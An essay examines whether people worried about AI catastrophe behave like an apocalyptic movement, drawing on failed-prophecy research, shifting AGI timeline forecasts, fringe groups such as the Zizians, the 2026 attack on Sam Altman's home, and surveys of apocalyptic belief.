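People on every side of the AI debate make the errors on this list. Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 per cent, which leaves very little room for a mistake in a long argument. An accelerationist who is sure that technology will fix whatever it breaks makes the opposite error. Executives who say that AI is coming whatever anyone does are being fatalistic. An AI company casts itself as the redeemer when it thinks the world will be safe only if it builds superintelligence before its rivals.

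None of these people is necessarily wrong. Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection, in which the chapter appeared, covers several dangers that would justify great pessimism, and Hughes accepts that people were right to be terrified during the Cuban missile crisis. Some individuals do change history, and humanity would be helpless against a nearby gamma-ray burst. Hughes asks people who notice one of the four tendencies in themselves to look for the alternatives they have ignored. For someone whose estimate is 99.5 per cent, that might mean working out what the number would be if one step of the argument failed. For the company racing to save the world, it would mean asking whether a law or treaty could achieve that instead.

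## Whether people worried about AI behave like an apocalyptic movement

Anyone who calls AI safety a doomsday cult is predicting how the people in it behave. Critics rarely spell the predictions out, but the main ones are these:

- They name a date for the end, and when it passes they name another without losing confidence.
- They hear little from outside critics and treat members who doubt as traitors.
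- They defer to a leader whose insight nobody else can match.
- The group takes over their money, work, homes and friendships.
- Some of them turn to violence.

A group can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. William Miller's followers, for example, set a date for Christ's return but had no history of violence.

### The trouble with the word "cult"

Sociologists once used "cult" fairly neutrally, for a small and loosely organised group whose beliefs were new to the society around it. In the 1970s, journalists began to use it for any strange group that might be dangerous, especially after November 1978, when more than 900 people died, most of them from poison, at the settlement of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple in Guyana. Most scholars now prefer "new religious movement".

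Sociologists of religion have two main objections to the word "cult". In popular use it means that a group manipulates its members, so people who use it tend not to check whether the group does. It also suggests that recruits can't resist. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), a study of the Unification Church, whose members the newspapers called Moonies. About nine in ten of the people who attended the church's residential workshops in Britain did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years.

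Some former members of abusive groups think "new religious movement" is too polite. "High-control group" is a reasonable compromise because it describes conduct outsiders can check, such as whether members are free to see their families, keep their money, and leave.

### What happened in Oak Park

Much of what people believe about failed prophecies comes from a single book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. She said beings in space had told her this by writing messages through her hand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, all pretending to believe.

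*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that no saucer came, and that Martin then received a message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters began to seek them out. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with something else one knows. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false, and can ease the pain by persuading others that it was true.

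Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims were false and that the psychologists knew it. Their theory required little recruiting before 21 December and a great deal afterwards, but Kelly found plenty beforehand. The psychologists wrote that no editor had published an August letter in which Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, announced the flood, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* had published it in September. They also treated similar events differently. They counted the more than an hour Martin spent explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots in early December as part of a period of minimal recruiting, but cited the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant two weeks later as an example of the group's new energy.

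The researchers also influenced what they were observing, and Riecken helped produce the book's best evidence that faith can survive disproof. Martin had told him that he was God's favourite son. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken confessed to doubts and asked for help, Laughead passionately explained why he himself had to keep believing. Riecken went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and began writing the message that called off the flood.

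The group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and her followers later produced 24 volumes of her teachings that neither defend nor describe the prophecy. Kelly calls this recanting, but it could equally be a way of saving face, since Martin was changing her account of what she had believed. Laughead suggested to the same editor that their spirits might have been lifted up, which is the sort of reinterpretation that scholars of failed prophecy describe. He and Martin continued to believe in messages from space, so their wider worldview survived the failed prophecy, although the prophecy won no wave of converts.

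Studies of other groups give the theory little more support. Researchers who studied a Pentecostal group after a failed apocalyptic prophecy in the early 1960s did not find the predicted burst of recruiting. In a Baha'i group, a failed prediction reduced membership, conviction and enthusiasm. Two influential reviews had concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but surviving groups are much easier to find and study than groups that broke up. Kelly checked the five groups that one of the reviews cited as survivors and found that two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members and the fate of another was impossible to verify.

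Some movements survive a failed prophecy. Seventh-day Adventism, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of Miller's failed prophecy of 1844. But there is little reason to think that failure normally strengthens belief, so there is little reason to assume that people who forecast an AI catastrophe would become more fervent if it didn't happen.

### Dates that moved in both directions

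The best record of how forecasters worried about AI treat their own predicted dates comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI is 50 per cent likely to have arrived. The table draws on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

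| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that people in AI safety leaned towards early dates |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | New models of progress in coding |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and discussion with another forecaster |
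| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | Same | Evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic |

Newspapers covered the January dates as a postponed apocalypse. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a "doom timeline" as delayed by about three years. The forecasters replied that several newspapers had compared their old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought AI might well take much longer. Their dates had still slipped, by more than two years in Kokotajlo's case.

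Kokotajlo predicted about the same date in 2025 as he had in 2020. In November 2020 he gave even odds that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030, and in November 2025 he was still saying "around 2030". The two milestones are not identical, but a date that always stayed the same distance away would have moved five years in that time. A sceptic could point to a shorter period in which his forecast did recede: at the end of 2022 he expected AGI in about four and a half years, and at the start of 2026 in about five.

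The forecasters also grade their own predictions. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027* and listed several misses. For example, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in the story but had not done so in reality. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. According to a note to the update, the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming what they already thought.

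The November revision depends mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sent four people to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts against the suspicion that they simply found what they expected to find.

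But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Everyone else has to trust the few people who have seen it, which is the closest that AI forecasting comes to the secret knowledge of an apocalyptic seer. METR did disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. A second auditor could also examine the same material if Anthropic or a legislature allowed it, which was never possible with Martin's messages from space.

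Critics can be too quick to say that a prophecy has failed. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, President Trump's adviser David Sacks said the doomers' predictions had been wrong, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said events had now effectively disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. Lovely reports both remarks in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an article for *MIT Technology Review*. That autumn, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their predicted dates, which is roughly what forecasters should do when the evidence weakens. A year later, METR's findings made the advisers' verdict look premature.

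The forecasters have not yet faced quite the same test as Martin's followers, because their main dates have not passed. Lifland and colleagues now expect that during 2027 AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers. If it doesn't, they should choose a new year and also become noticeably less confident in their methods. Their forecast sensibly assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but that assumption could also serve as an excuse if the forecast fails. They could prevent this by saying now what would count as a slowdown.

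### Disagreement and deference

People who fear an AI catastrophe often argue about it with one another in public. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, another AI safety group, put the chance of this at about 6 per cent and tried to define the prediction precisely enough that events could prove it wrong. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz responded in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of their 2027 milestone was below 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought Lifland and colleagues should have changed their minds months before.

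Criticism has also changed the forecasts. According to a note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland revised the model behind *AI 2027* in response to feedback in May 2025, a month after publishing it, and his dates became later. A critic then found more errors. The forecasters conceded several of them and dropped one of their arguments.

Yudkowsky, whose essays persuaded many members of the community that AI was dangerous, is the obvious candidate for the charismatic leader, but he has not been able to make them do what he wants. Many people who learned to worry from reading him now work for the companies he wants governments to stop. Christiano, who takes the danger very seriously, estimates the probability of catastrophe at about half Yudkowsky's figure.

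There is better evidence of subtler social pressure. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to become interested in AI safety. In mid-2024 he moved his median three years earlier, and later recalled that this was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned from them, since some knew things he didn't, or he may have been conforming, and he may not be able to tell which. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the organisations that focus on existential risk a small world, and mentions that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. When several members of such a circle raise the same alarm in the same week, an outsider should not count their warnings as independent evidence.

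People worried about AI disagree about the most frightening claims. In November 2026 Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or that someone would overthrow the government. According to Mother Jones, even people who fear such events more commonly think they are a few years away and not inevitable.

Belief in AI catastrophe can change how people live. Some give up careers, move to be near others who share the concern, or stop planning for retirement. Such changes alone don't show that a group is high-control, because anyone who expected a disaster might make them without being told to. How a group treats people who leave is a better sign. In one well-known case, the pressure on someone leaving came from an AI company. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed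 that refusing would cost him equity that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported on it.

### Small groups at the edge

A few groups have fitted the description much better. The worst was the circle around Ziz LaSota, usually called the Zizians, which probably never had more than about a dozen core members. Abrams links the group to six deaths and says that LaSota came to see AI as a threat and to accept violence as a way to stop it. The dead were a landlord in California, a married couple in Pennsylvania, a border patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's own associates.

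LaSota was originally part of the rationalist community, but Abrams notes that LaSota does not represent it. By 2019 the relationship was hostile, and police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against a rationalist organisation's retreat. The group held views that few other rationalists share, including a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can be separate people. Concern about AI does not explain the group's choice of victims well, since the landlord was in a dispute with members over rent and the agent died after a traffic stop.

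Leverage Research, a San Francisco Bay Area organisation with a few dozen members at its height, was not violent, but Zoe Curzi, a former member, described a high degree of control in a 2021 essay. She wrote that in long psychological sessions, members confided in colleagues who could also have power over their work. Some members came to fear that harmful mental influences were passing between them. Leverage also wanted to save the world, but AI was not its main subject.

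Thousands of people answer surveys run by the rationalists' best-known blogs, so these two groups together probably make up about 1 per cent of the community, which makes them a poor basis for describing everyone else. The community's ideas could still be harmful, because six deaths are a lot for a population of that size, even if one group accounts for all of them. A fair test would compare how often abusive groups form in this community and in other networks of young, highly educated people who share houses and live far from their families, but nobody seems to have done this.

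Fear of AI could plausibly make matters worse, because someone who thinks a group's work may decide whether humanity survives can justify demanding almost anything from its members. But such a belief can also be reasonable. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos thought the outcome of a world war might depend on them. They lived behind a fence, let censors read their letters, could not tell relatives where they were, and greatly admired their director. An observer who judged the project by how they lived might have wrongly concluded that the bomb was a fantasy.

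### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had already told the makers of a podcast that he thought AI would probably end the human race. Abrams reports that Moreno-Gama had written a manifesto with a list of AI executives to kill. Andreessen blamed the attack on an apocalypse cult.

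If that account is right, the attacker acted out of fear of extinction and chose his target because of it. Abrams argues that apocalyptic rhetoric creates urgency and makes ordinary moral rules seem not to apply, and compares its role to that of end-times beliefs in the Islamic State. An important difference is that the Islamic State ordered and celebrated attacks, whereas Mowshowitz condemned violence outright. His condemnation is evidence against calling the attack the movement's policy, though earlier warnings may still have influenced the attacker.

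Expecting the end of the world isn't enough to explain the attack either. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anybody. Something else about the attacker must have mattered, and the warnings may have directed an anger he already had. To show that the warnings made violence more likely, researchers would need to count attacks and threats over several years and compare places or periods with more and less alarming coverage.

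The attack is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. In 2020 people in Britain set fire to phone masts because they falsely believed that 5G signals spread Covid-19. In 1856 John Brown and his followers killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas, and slavery was as wrong as he believed. Both groups would have acted much the same way whether or not their beliefs were true.

The attack does affect how people should talk. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to base what they say on facts, not fear. This is good advice against exaggeration and against language that treats particular people as legitimate targets. But if the best reading of the evidence gave a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die, even the most sober statement of it would be terrifying.

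### Who wants to prevent the end

Research on the general public gives a broader picture of what apocalyptic believers support. The survey that found less support for preventive measures among people who expect God to end the world, and more among those who expect humans to do it soon, was the work of Matthew Billet, then a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and three colleagues. Altogether they questioned more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, they found that people's ideas about the end of the world differ along five dimensions:

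- how soon it will come;
- how far humans will cause it;
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- how much influence the person feels they have over it;
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers developed the questionnaire through six pilot studies and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each person read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They then rated its severity and said how much harm from it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national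 budget.

People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. People who expected a divine ending showed weaker support for prevention. Both patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies. Neither UBC Psychology nor Petrova says how strong the links were, so some may be small.

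People who thought the end would be good were more willing to tolerate the harm, as one might expect, but they were also more supportive of extreme measures against it. The researchers had no good explanation for this. Perhaps some of these respondents liked drastic action.

People who warn about AI would mostly score high on belief that the end of the world will have human causes, score low on belief in divine ones, and expect the end to be bad, so their demands for treaties and regulation fit the general pattern. But they are not typical of nonreligious people, who thought the end was less imminent than religious respondents did.

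The findings support Abrams's worry about violence less than they might seem to. The extreme measures in the survey were ones a government would take, and supporting an enormous budget for pandemic defence does not make someone more likely to throw a petrol bomb. Also, only about 280 people would have answered questions about technological risks, and AI was only one of those risks.

Billet and colleagues treat beliefs about the end of the world as shaping how people respond to particular dangers, but the influence could also go the other way. A person who has read a lot about nuclear weapons might first conclude that nuclear war is likely, and for that reason tell a researcher that humans will probably bring about the end of the world. Her apocalyptic belief would then be a summary of her views about risk. A survey could distinguish these possibilities by following the same people for several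 years and checking which belief changed first.
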